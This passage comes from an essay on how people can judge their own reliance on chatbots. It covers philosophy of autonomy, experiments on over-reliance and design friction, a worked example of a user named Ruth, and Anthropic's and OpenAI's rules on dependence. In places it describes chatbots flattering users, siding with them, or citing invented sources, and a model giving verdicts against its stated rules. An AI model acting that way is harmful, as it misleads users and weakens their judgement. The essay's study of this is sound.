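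Frankfurt also describes three addicts. One acts on his craving but wishes he didn't, another never considers whether he wants to act on it, and a third is delighted to be addicted. The comparison helps even if chatbot use isn't an addiction. Ruth might wish she rang her cousin at night instead of opening the chatbot, might never have thought about it, or might be glad of the arrangement. She endorses it only if she is glad of it. Even then, her approval doesn't show that she could stop, since the delighted addict would take the drug whether he approved or not.

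The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the objection that people don't approve of many traits that are fully their own, so approval can't be what makes a trait one's own. This is a serious problem for a theory of the self, but a less serious one for a standard for habits, because Ruth already knows that the habit is hers and only has to decide whether to keep it.

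A harder problem is that reflection can itself go wrong. If a chatbot has told Ruth for a year that she handles her family wisely, she may approve of its advice because of the flattery. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin tried to deal with such cases in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981). He held that people are autonomous only when they identify with what motivates them, and that the process of identifying must meet certain conditions. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes a later version, in which no influence may "make the process of identification in some way alien to the individual". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and "unacceptable social conditioning" among the influences that Dworkin's approach excludes.

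The word "unacceptable" is vague. Ruth's mother also shaped her views on apologies, and few people would call that manipulation. Vice argues that someone could meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. The conditions are useful for Ruth anyway, because they cover how she came to approve as well as whether she does.

Dworkin later dropped the demand that people actually identify with their motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he required instead that they be able to ask whether they do. This suits busy people better, since Ruth doesn't have to reflect on every letter to the gas company as long as she could, and could act on her answer.

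### Six requirements

Ruth would need six things to review her use of a chatbot in this sense. The list is an inference from the standard and from research on how people use chatbots. It doesn't come from Frankfurt or Dworkin, and nobody has tested it as a set.

To review her delegation in an informed way, a person needs a record of what she handed over and must learn how it turned out. To judge it by her own aims, she needs a standard she set beforehand and enough unaided ability to apply it. She also needs time set aside to think without hurry, and a workable alternative so that she can act on her conclusion.

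| Requirement | The apology | The verdict on who was wrong | The nightly talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record | Her own notes, next to the letter she sent | What she thought before she asked | How often she talked, and about what |
| A standard fixed beforehand | "It must name what I did" | "I must be able to put my sister's side fairly" | "I still tell my cousin what matters" |
| Unaided ability | She can tell when a draft avoids the point | She can notice which facts are missing | She can get through a bad night, or describe it to a friend |
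| News of the outcome | How her sister takes the words | What other people at the funeral remember | Her sleep, mood and friendships over months |
| A workable alternative | A clumsy letter or a phone call | Her cousin, or a few days' wait | A friend who answers, or a diary |
| An occasion | Before the next difficult letter | Before she acts on the answer | A date in the calendar |

People need a record to review their own delegation because memory is unreliable. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people often mistook a chatbot's ideas for their own after a week. What people tell others may be no more reliable. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of using AI denied it. Students have an obvious reason to lie about this, so the result is weak evidence about honest mistakes, but it's a reason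 to prefer logs to questionnaires. Even so, a chat history includes only what Ruth typed. To see whether a verdict changed her mind, she would also need a record of what she thought before typing.

Ruth should set the standard beforehand because almost any result can look like success afterwards. Once her sister has rung, Ruth may decide that a call was all she ever wanted from the letter. People can have good reasons to change their aims, but if Ruth wrote down her original aim, she will at least know that she has changed it.

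The three tasks also differ in how much Ruth can learn from the outcome. Her sister reacts to the apology quickly, but if she rings, it may be because of Christmas rather than the apology. A verdict that Ruth did nothing wrong may have no visible result. The effects of the nightly talks may take months to appear, and by then many other things will have happened that could also explain them.

Some people have no good alternative to a chatbot. A man with no friends nearby and a six-month wait for a therapist may think carefully about his nightly conversations with it and approve of them. His approval is sincere, but it shows only that the chatbot is better than nothing, and he might choose differently if he had someone to call.

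### Evidence on unaided ability

The largest body of evidence on whether people keep the ability to work unaided comes from mathematics. Rismanchian and colleagues used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online learning platform, to compare word problems with graph problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but this is much harder with a graph problem, where they have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

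After ChatGPT's release, the time that college students spent on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% at high-school level and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5, where children are about ten. Greater efficiency probably doesn't explain the fall, because the time students spent on word problems in placement tests fell by 11.6% when the tests were unsupervised but didn't fall when they were supervised.

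The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% over the eleven quarters, again relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would, for example, lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. The true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

The students' odds of a correct answer rose by 85% in unsupervised tests, while their supervised results got worse. Anyone who reviewed their use of AI by looking only at their unsupervised work would have concluded that they were getting better at word problems.

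Rismanchian and colleagues inferred AI use from these patterns without observing it directly. The study-time records and test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can say that a particular student used a chatbot and then failed a question. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

Randomised experiments make the causal explanation more plausible. The researchers cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Students with access did 48% better than the others in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without GPT-4. The researchers also cite three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading but left them less persistent and less successful at later tasks they did alone.

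None of these studies tested apologies, moral judgement or coping with distress. Most also concern people still learning a skill rather than people who might lose one. Ruth has been apologising to her sister since childhood and may not forget how within a year. The risk is greater for a 19-year-old who has never written a difficult letter alone and may never learn how. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that beginners who rely on fluent answers never build up the knowledge they would need to judge later ones. They base this claim on theories of learning and don't test it.

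How much ability is enough also depends on the task. People who can't cook can still tell when a meal is bad. Ruth might likewise lose the ability to write an apology but still recognise one that avoids the point.

### Judging a chatbot as people judge a doctor

Some people would say that all this makes the review sound harder than it is. Most patients can't follow their doctor's reasoning, and most shopkeepers can't follow their accountant's. But patients still change doctors when a treatment keeps failing, and shopkeepers choose an accountant whom other shopkeepers recommend. Ruth could judge a chatbot the same way. She can notice that its letters keep making her sister angrier even if she can't write good letters herself.

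Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives this view a philosophical basis. A doctor may have good evidence that a patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless, while the patient has none and might not understand it. But she has good reason to think that the doctor has made the necessary enquiries, and Hardwig argues that this makes her belief rational. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, since each person can check only a tiny part of it. He concludes that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on her condition and then diagnoses herself will probably make a worse diagnosis than her doctor.

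If Hardwig is right, people can rely on others sensibly without much unaided ability. But his argument gives less support to reviewing delegation by its results. He thinks a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks and generally has to ask other experts whether a doctor is any good. He also limits his argument to beliefs for which there is evidence. Those include beliefs about what funeral flowers cost, and perhaps about which treatments help with grief. There are no experts on what Ruth should own up to, so she has nobody to ask whether the chatbot chose well.

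Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers whether laypeople can find their own evidence about whom to believe. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman also imagines someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the stranger until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. A chatbot that gives a verdict on the funeral is in much the same position as the stranger because it has only Ruth's account, and she can see that without knowing anything about how chatbots work.

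Judging an adviser by results works well when there are many results. Suppose Ruth acts on a chatbot's advice in three serious family matters a year, and that a good adviser would be wrong 20% of the time and a poor one 40%. Her chance of seeing no more than one bad result is about 90% with the good adviser and still about 65% with the poor one. So a year that seems to have gone well tells her little about which kind she has, even if she can recognise every bad result, which she probably can't. A doctor's reputation draws on hundreds of patients with similar complaints, but other users' results can't help Ruth in the same way because their family situations differ from hers.

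People can review their delegation of routine letters and factual questions to a chatbot in roughly the way they review an accountant, because there are many cases and the results are easy to see, such as whether a bank refunds a disputed charge. This method is weakest for rare and serious personal decisions.

### Review with outside aids

Others would accept that people can review their delegation, but only with help. Nobody expects a manager to oversee a company from memory, without accounts or meetings. On this view, it is just as unrealistic to expect Ruth to notice a gradual change in her own habits when she misremembers who wrote what and nothing prompts her to look. With a log of her requests, a fixed date for reviewing them and someone to discuss them with, she could review her delegation as well as most managers review theirs.

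Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, report on a workshop that considered a similar problem in schools. They list four conditions for meaningful oversight from earlier research:

- limits on what the AI does in morally sensitive areas
- a shared understanding of the task between the person and the AI
- responsibilities that match how much control the person really has
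- a clear link between what the AI does and what people decided

The principle that responsibility should match control supports the case for aids. It would be unfair to blame Ruth for not overseeing a habit if she had no practical way to see how large it had become.

Aids such as usage charts can fairly easily provide a record and an occasion for review, but they help less with the other requirements. A chart might show that Ruth talked to a chatbot on 26 nights last month, but she still has to decide whether that is too many, and the chart can't provide someone else to ring. The chart's designer also chooses what to count. If it counts minutes, Ruth may worry about long conversations that did her good and overlook a ten-second question that ended a friendship.

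People also have to want to use the aids. Viberg and colleagues cite a study of AI-supported teacher training in which having some say over the training most helped teachers who already wanted to improve. Aids for reviewing chatbot use might likewise most help people who would have reviewed it anyway. The workshop's participants considered oversight necessary but not sufficient, and pointed out that it often involves collecting a lot of data. Ruth might reasonably not want a detailed log of her nightly talks, which would be as private as a diary.

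### When use has changed the reviewer

The most pessimistic view is that review fails where people need it most. One argument for this view is that reviewing a judgement can take the same ability as making it. Someone who can't cook can still tell when a meal tastes bad. But if Ruth asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, she can see that it has judged her sister unfairly only by working out what a fair judgement would be, which is the task she handed over. As she loses the ability to do that, the chatbot's verdicts will seem better to her.

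Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, warn that the loss of independent judgement could become permanent. They argue that AI, unlike earlier tools, can take over the weighing and combining of evidence that expertise depends on. Regaining independent judgement could then take more effort than people are willing to make, though their position paper doesn't measure how much effort that would be. They don't think the loss is inevitable. They blame delegation without clear boundaries, and note that people have always reorganised their thinking around new tools.

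The other argument is about preferences. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story to criticise the idea that a society is fair if it gives people what they want. The fox thinks he loses nothing by going without the grapes, but he thinks this only because he can't have them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which people's wants adjust to their circumstances without their noticing.

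Ruth's wants might adjust in a similar way. After a year of nightly talks with the chatbot, she finds that her cousin replies slowly and talks about herself a little too readily. She calmly reviews a complete log and concludes that she prefers the chatbot. This shift is possible, since a month of personal conversations made participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial more willing to choose a chatbot. If using a chatbot makes people approve of using it, the heaviest users may pass the test of endorsement most easily.

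But a preference isn't suspect just because it has changed. Many people come to enjoy running only after months of doing it. Elster distinguished the fox from people who deliberately train themselves to want something different. Ruth could ask herself whether she would keep the preference if she knew where it came from. She probably would if she likes the chatbot because it is available at three in the morning, but if she likes it because it always takes her side, realising that may make her like it less.

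Unlike the fox, who can't reach the grapes, Ruth can still try the alternative. She could ring her cousin every few nights for a month and then decide again. Her preferences wouldn't go back to what they were a year ago, but she would be comparing the chatbot with recent conversations instead of a fading memory. Even five minutes with a stranger changed some people's minds in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The argument from preferences is therefore strongest when the alternative is no longer available, for example because the cousin has stopped expecting her calls.

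The pessimistic view is most convincing for verdicts. It is less convincing for letters, because Ruth may still recognise a bad draft and her sister will react to it. The nightly talks fall in between, because Ruth could learn a good deal by keeping a log, setting a review date and making phone calls for a month, provided she still has someone to ring.

### Asking the chatbot about itself

The easiest way to review one's use of a chatbot is to ask the chatbot. One in five companion users in the Elon University survey had used AI to do this. Whether it helps depends on what they ask it for.

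Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to go through the past year's conversations and list every time she asked who was in the wrong. She can check the list by opening a few of the conversations. She could also ask the chatbot for questions to think about, or to remind her to look again in March. None of this requires the chatbot to judge whether she is better off.

If she asks the chatbot whether she relies on it too much, she is asking for another verdict based only on her own account, as she did with the quarrel. If it tends to agree with her about her sister, it may well agree with her about this too. It may tell her that talking every night is a healthy way to process grief or, if she sounds worried, that she is wise to be concerned. It also has no information about whether her cousin has noticed that she rings less often.

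A second chatbot might not be much more independent. Xu and colleagues argue that groups of similar language models tend to settle on a shared answer too early, as like-minded people do in meetings, and that their training encourages this. They support the claim with earlier research and don't test it on questions about people's own habits. Still, two chatbots could agree simply because they heard the same one-sided story. Ruth would learn more from one conversation with her cousin, who has seen her on Sundays throughout the year.

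### How much reviewing is enough

If Ruth can't simply trust her first judgement about the chatbot, it isn't obvious why she should trust her review of that judgement. She might need a second review to check the first, and a third to check the second. The philosopher Gary Watson raised this objection to Frankfurt in 1975. Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Watson thought it arbitrary to stop at desires about desires, when people could also have desires about those.

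Frankfurt replied by comparing reflection to arithmetic. Someone who has added up a bill and checked the total could keep checking indefinitely, but she can reasonably stop once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different result. Similarly, a person can stop reflecting when no conflict remains and further thought seems unlikely to produce one.

This is sensible advice for sums, but getting the same answer again is reassuring only if the method works. If Ruth adds up the bill five times on a calculator with a faulty key, she may get the same wrong total every time. Similarly, if flattery has shaped her view of the chatbot, she could reflect on it five times and approve of it every time. Frankfurt later described the state in which a person can stop reflecting as the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" it. Peeters thinks this is too weak. Adaptive preferences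 show why, since someone who has fully adapted to the chatbot has no inclination to change anything.

A better way to check a total is to add the figures differently. Ruth could similarly spend two weeks without the chatbot, or ask someone who knows her. If the results agree with her own reflections, she has more than those reflections to justify ending the review. She would need to reopen it only if something changed, for example if the chatbot got a new model, a friend complained or she moved to another city.

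Too much reviewing can also do harm. Peeters argues that people who constantly inspect their motives can become obsessively self-controlled, and may lose trust in themselves and forget to act. Frankfurt (2005) acknowledged part of this harm, writing that the ability to stand back and judge oneself "impairs our capacity for untroubled spontaneity". Someone who pauses before every message to ask whether she would endorse sending it isn't obviously better off than someone who lets a chatbot write all her messages.

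Reviewing kinds of task instead of single answers takes less time. If Ruth has 40 conversations a month with a chatbot and spends five minutes examining each, that takes 40 hours a year. If she sorts them into four kinds and spends an hour on each kind twice a year, it takes eight. She would still have to check individual answers when the stakes justify it, under the rule of weighing the effort of checking against the errors it catches. But she wouldn't have to decide each time whether to ask the chatbot at all.

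Reviewing kinds of task greatly reduces the thinking Ruth has to do, but the saving depends on sorting the tasks well. "Messages to family" would include both a birthday greeting and the apology about the funeral, and a rule that suited one would be wrong for the other. She also still has to recognise which kind of task she is dealing with. She might decide to let the chatbot polish her apologies but never draft them. She would then have to notice, late at night and upset, that she was about to ask for a draft. Because everything happens in one window, she could easily break her rule without noticing.

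### When everyone approves and everyone loses

Even if every user reviewed their own use perfectly, they could all end up worse off. Suppose everyone in a group of friends confides in five others, who also confide in them. Each person gains 3 points of convenience by taking their troubles to a chatbot instead. But each of their five confidants loses 1 point, because people feel closer to friends who confide in them. Someone who considers only their own gain will endorse the change. Once everyone has made it, each person has gained 3 points and lost 5.

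If Ruth alone starts confiding in her friends again, she gives up her 3 points and still loses 5, because her friends keep talking to their chatbots. She could regret what has happened to the group and still correctly conclude that she is better off confiding in her chatbot.

If Ruth knows and cares about her friends' losses, she will see that they lose 5 points from her choice while she gains only 3, and she would not endorse it. The gap between individual approval and the collective result therefore depends partly on what people consider when they reflect. But few people would think of their silence as a loss to anyone, since many keep their troubles to themselves to spare their friends.

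The loss is harder to see with writing, because each person contributes so little to it. In Baumler and colleagues' study, editing AI drafts made people's letters more alike, but a single polished cover letter makes no noticeable difference to the language. If nearly all applicants send polished letters, though, employers learn less from each one, and applicants who write well lose their advantage. Each applicant still has reason to use a chatbot, since an unpolished letter now looks careless. Participants in the workshop that Viberg and colleagues describe also worried that AI could make people think and interact more alike, but they didn't measure this.

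Friends won't necessarily confide in one another less, since the young adults who used chatbots for support were also more likely to talk to friends and family. The points example shows only that individual approval can't settle the matter.

A collective change could also undermine later reviews. If people get out of the habit of listening to one another's troubles, someone who decides to give up her nightly talks with a chatbot may find nobody to talk to instead. She might then review her use again and sincerely endorse it, because the chatbot has become the best choice she has. Her friends could be in the same position.

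Small groups can sometimes solve this problem by agreement. Ruth and her sister could promise to write to each other without help, however clumsy the letters, and each would know the other was making the same effort. Thousands of job applicants who have never met can't make such an agreement.

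## Tested ways of prompting people to think again

If Ruth and her sister promised to write to each other without help, the promise would make Ruth pause before opening the chatbot. Designers have tried to create similar pauses with software by adding what they call friction, a deliberate step that slows people down or makes them do more of the work themselves. This step can come before the chatbot's answer, within it, after it, or weeks later.

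### Before the answer

The best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It borrowed its approach from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first hunch. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, picking the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

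When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they faced one of the three obstacles. None of the obstacles worked clearly better than the others. People working without AI still did best on these questions, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those who faced an obstacle and 8% for those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

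Across all the questions, however, accuracy was almost the same with the obstacles (57%) as without them (56%), because people who faced an obstacle rejected more bad advice but also a little more good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that when it was right, people with an obstacle found the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for the others.

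People found the versions with obstacles more complex but didn't like them significantly less. The main evidence that effective designs are unpopular is a correlation between liking or trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong.

With chatbots, the value of working alone first seems to depend on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people documents of varying reliability about contamination in a town and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. The researchers scored the essays mainly on the number of valid arguments:

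| When people could use the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. When they had 30 minutes, those who started alone did better, but no difference between any two groups was statistically significant. If Ruth has to answer her sister before her train leaves, drafting alone first may only make her letter worse. The experiment didn't test whether starting alone helps people catch errors, because the researchers found no errors in the chatbot's answers when they tried it out.

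Making people do something before they see the AI's answer can even increase over-reliance. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. The assistant first asked half of them about their preferences, for instance whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

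People who had answered the questions spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, while the others spent 81. They accepted 52% of flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and 76% of good ones, compared with 61%. They were also more satisfied. They were most likely to miss flaws in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. The questions had made them think about what they liked, but not about what could be wrong with the recommendation, and seem to have left them feeling understood.

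### Within the answer

A chatbot could also show how uncertain its answers are. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against each answer, each with its own score. A third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no sign of uncertainty.

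None of the displays made people more accurate. The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw the diagram opened a linked web page for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people shown no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less. Participants mostly liked the single score and the diagram but disagreed about the shading. The displays may have failed partly because models are often overconfident, so a word without shading can still be wrong. Plain language may work better, as the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers.

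The diagram result casts some doubt on having chatbots present opposing arguments. Xu and colleagues propose, but don't test, having several AI systems disagree in front of the user, with one as devil's advocate, so that the user has to decide between them. People who saw the diagram checked less even though it showed them counterarguments, perhaps because the AI seemed to have done the checking already. But the diagram also gave a verdict, and showing counterarguments without one might work differently.

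Links to sources have worked better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 experiment, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Without sources or an explanation, people agreed with 78% of the AI's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones. When sources were added, they agreed with 68% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. When an explanation was added instead, they agreed more often with both, at 83% and 78%. People also thought that answers with sources were better justified.

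Even so, people with sources accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. The researchers had made sure the sources were real and mostly accurate. A chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages could make its wrong answers more convincing.

The most demanding option is a chatbot that gives no answers and replies only with questions. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no chatbot, and with six deliberately awkward ones, including one of this kind. People who used it later remembered about 78% of what they had written, compared with 38% for the ordinary chatbot and 88% for writing alone. They also felt much more strongly that the text was theirs than when they used the ordinary chatbot.

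One participant found the questions "pretty helpful" for deciding what to think about. Another, who already knew what to argue, wanted supporting facts but got more questions. A different version asked people to write a tentative answer before it replied. It frustrated them least of the six versions, but it was the only one that didn't improve their memory of the text. The study didn't measure how often people accepted wrong answers.

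### After the answer

Many people who accept a wrong answer already suspect something is wrong with it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who said afterwards that they had noticed the specific error accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected a problem accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern among nine heavily reliant people doing a quiz. They paused as if in doubt, then asked the chatbot another question instead of checking elsewhere.

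A prompt to verify could lead people to check such a suspicion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two such prompts on 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news story, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

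People prompted to examine the assumptions missed the fewest errors and those prompted to consider changes missed the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt. In an adjusted analysis in the same paper, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence that such prompts help. There was no sign that the prompts made people reject good drafts. People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination didn't clearly work better.

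### Over weeks

Usage summaries and break reminders are easy to build, but little or no trial evidence seems to have been published on either for chatbots. The closest evidence comes from social media studies cited by Chen and Gero, in which goal reminders and time limits reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, though such measures often annoyed people. The benefit may not carry over to chatbots, because session length is a poor guide to what someone has delegated. A reminder set for one hour might interrupt one of Ruth's nightly talks, but it wouldn't appear when she spends ten seconds asking whether to apologise.

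*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) tested a planned break from chatbots. For four days, 10 knowledge workers stopped using chatbots and wrote in an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use one, at least five times a day. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the break changed. But the diary is useful because it records the moment before a request, which a chat history leaves out.

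*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a much larger experiment. The 2,895 people who qualified used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. A browser extension blocked AI sites and checked people's recent ChatGPT conversations for lapses.

The main result suggests that using AI can itself contribute to loneliness, because the researchers varied use at random. The month-long ChatGPT trial couldn't establish this for its heaviest users. But participants knew whether they had given up AI, which may have influenced what they did and reported. The sample also left out anyone who wouldn't stop for $40 a week, and those people may be the most reliant.

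### What friction costs

The usual worry about friction is that it makes people more suspicious without making them better judges. They then reject some wrong answers they would have accepted, but also some right ones. The experiments that measured both show that this happens with some aids but not others:

| Aid | Trial | Acceptance of wrong answers | Acceptance of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
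| Choosing first, waiting or clicking | Buçinca and colleagues | Down 16 points | Down about 5 points |
| Links to sources | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Down 10 points | Up 6 points |
| An explanation | *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Up 5 points | Up 11 points |
| Questions about preferences | Zheng and colleagues | Up 13 points | Up 15 points |

Only the first row shows the expected trade-off. Sources helped with both kinds of answer, probably because they gave people evidence about the particular question, which a 30-second wait does not.

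Where the trade-off exists, its net effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the obstacles raised people's accuracy by about 19 percentage points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 on those it got right. Overall accuracy therefore improves only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, the obstacles would cause about four extra mistakes in every 100 questions. As chatbots improve, the same obstacles become harder to justify, unless the AI's rare errors do much more harm than the mistakes the obstacles cause.

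Friction also takes time. Chen and Gero's participants took about three minutes to write a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and about six with the one that only asked questions. All six awkward versions took longer on average than writing with no chatbot at all. When one version required prompts of at least 20 words, a participant padded them with repeated letters. Another complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites research suggesting that a moderate amount of friction works best, because people skim when there is too little and feel burdened when there is too much.

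Friction may also give the most help to people who already enjoy hard thinking and so need it least. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoyed hard thinking. On questions the AI got wrong, the obstacles raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about 20 percentage points on the easier half of the task, which was finding the ingredient to replace. People who dislike hard thinking may therefore still benefit when friction requires only a little more of it.

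### Aids to checking and aids to reviewing

Nearly all these aids help people check an output rather than review their delegation. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) notes that most research on reliance has used questions with objective answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) says that reliance has been studied less in writing than in decision-making. It found that people relied less on an AI for writing when the researchers described the AI as having values.

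Of the aids tested in these experiments, only a planned break from chatbots helps people review their delegation. It lets them find out how well they manage alone and whether their alternatives still work. But they have to do the reviewing themselves, and someone who stays away for the money and returns the day the payments stop may never have considered whether they were better off without the chatbot.

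Most of the other experiments lasted an hour or less, so they couldn't show a change of habit. The deactivation experiment came closest, because the researchers asked people two weeks after it ended how much they were using ChatGPT. That follow-up could show whether people had gone straight back to their old habits, but it was too early to show whether a new habit would last.

### A month of Ruth's messages

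Without a tested tool for reviewing her delegation, Ruth could start with her own chat history, which she can export much as the people who donated theirs to researchers did. Suppose she does this at the end of September, sorts the month's conversations by hand and compares them with those from March:

| What Ruth counts | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to family that she asked for help with | 6 | 6 |
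| Of these, messages she drafted herself first | 5 | 1 |
| Questions about who was wrong or what to do | 2 | 9 |
| Nights spent talking about her day | 3 | 17 |

The second row shows that she has gone from having her letters polished to having them written, a change that doesn't appear in the first row. When she reads the nine questions, she finds that in four of them she asked for a judgement only by typing "yes" when the chatbot offered one. She mentioned something her sister might have said in her own defence in only two.

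The log doesn't show which letters she sent or how much she changed them first. She can find out by comparing the drafts with the messages on her phone. The log also leaves out chats she deleted and anything she asked a different chatbot.

Other gaps are harder to fill. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chat records document what people say next but mostly not what they privately believe or later decide. Ruth can see that the chatbot told her she wasn't to blame for the funeral, but not whether she already thought so. A diary like the office workers' could fill that gap. She also can't tell from the log whether the 17 nights replaced calls to her cousin or hours of lying awake. Her phone's call list might show whether she called her cousin less, and her cousin could tell her more.

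Suppose Ruth decides that she doesn't mind the nightly talks but wants to write her own first drafts to her family again. She can check October's log to see how often she did. She sends only about six such messages a month, so one bad quarrel could change the result, and she should probably wait until Christmas before deciding whether the habit has changed.

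## What chatbot makers do about reliance

Ruth now wants to write her own first drafts, but if she asks a chatbot for one late at night, the chatbot will probably write it. She could keep to her decision more easily if the chatbot helped her. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how their chatbots should respond when people rely on them.

### The published rules

Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) to shape Claude's character in training. The document accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in how to write it, so Claude should normally just write the code. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

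The second example is someone who relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it, whereas it gives the coder the code without comment. Ruth's apology falls between these examples because she needs a piece of text, but the text is part of a relationship.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to fixed rules. They argue that if Anthropic taught Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone discussed their feelings, Claude might learn to care more about avoiding blame than about the person. They concede that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate.

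OpenAI has a firmer rule on relationships, which neither users nor companies that build on its models can override. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* forbids any relationship with a user that undermines the person's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends. An acceptable reply warns that this could leave them lonelier and asks whether they have told their friends how they feel. A reply that encourages the user to turn to ChatGPT instead breaks the rule.

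OpenAI also wants its models to help people decide for themselves. When a user asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should begin by telling them that only they can decide.

Applied to Ruth, the two sets of rules would work roughly like this:

| Ruth's request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "Write my apology" | Write it, unless she has said she wants to do this herself or there are signs that relying on Claude is bad for her | Write it |
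| "Should I apologise?" | Speak frankly, as a knowledgeable friend would, but respect her right to decide | Help her think it through without deciding for her |
| Nightly talks | Support her and show an interest in who else she can talk to | Support her without weakening her wish to talk to other people |

OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's standard differ most on writing. If Ruth could no longer write her own apologies but saw her family as often as before, she wouldn't have lost any of the relationships that OpenAI's rule protects. Anthropic's standard could still count her reliance as a problem if she would object to it on reflection.

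Both companies present these rules as aims. OpenAI usually writes its rules up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The models can fall well short of the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, readily gave verdicts in *LLMs as Oracles*.

### Guessing what someone would endorse

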